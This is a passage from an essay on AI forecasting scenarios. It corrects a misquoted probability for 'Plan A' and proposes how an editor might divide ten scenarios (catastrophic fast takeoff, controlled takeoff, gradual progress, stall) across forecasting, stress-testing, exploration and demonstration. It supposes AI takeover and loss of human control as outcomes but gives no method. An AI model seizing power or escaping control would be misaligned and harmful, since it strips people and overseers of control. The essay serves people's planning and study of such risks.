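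Even careful readers can get probabilities wrong. Hamamoto originally gave 42% as the team's estimate of Plan A's chance of success, and later corrected it. The figure is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if the government attempts the plan. Multiplying it by the chance of an attempt, which the authors put at 3–15%, gives a chance of about 1–6% that both happen. The words "not a prediction" on the front page didn't prevent this mistake, but printing the two probabilities side by side might have.

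### Dividing ten scenarios

Suppose an editor has money for ten scenarios. The editor gives a 10% chance to a fast takeoff that ends in catastrophe, 20% to a fast takeoff in which humans keep control, 50% to gradual progress and 20% to a stall. A reasonable division might look like this:

| Purpose | Fast takeoff, catastrophe | Fast takeoff, humans keep control | Gradual progress | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
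| Forecast | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Stress test of a government's emergency plans | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Exploration | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Demonstration | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

In the forecast collection, each of the ten stories represents 10% of the probability, so readers who count the stories will get the editor's estimates. If the editor's estimate for fast takeoff rose from 30% to 60%, the number of stories depicting one should rise from three to six. The exploration wouldn't have to change, because all four futures would still be plausible.

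The stress tests lean toward catastrophe because a catastrophe would strain an emergency plan the most. The two stories about humans keeping control could cover a coup or sudden mass unemployment, and those about gradual progress could cover ransomware and fraud. The story about a stall could include a financial crash. For a pension fund, the editor might reverse the proportions and commission five stories about stalls.

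For the demonstrations, the editor should choose possibilities that people doubt. Few people need convincing that progress could stall, so the editor includes no stories about that. Many doubt that AI could take over, and others doubt that humans could control a superintelligence, so the editor includes four stories about each, which reach the outcome by different routes in case some contain a mistake. The two stories about gradual progress could show people losing control without a sudden takeoff. An editor with less money would lose the least by shrinking this collection, since one sound story is enough to show that something is possible.

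If the scenarios are meant to support recommendations, the editor should choose the plans and let the authors work out how they end. Ten scenarios would be enough to try five plans twice, once with a fast takeoff and once with slower progress. The editor could give one scenario about each plan to its supporters and the other to its critics, who have more reason to look for how it could fail. In *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a post on further work, Larsen calls for a large set of competing scenarios, some of them predictions and some of them plans. He points out that nobody has publicly worked through the rival plans in as much depth as Plan A.
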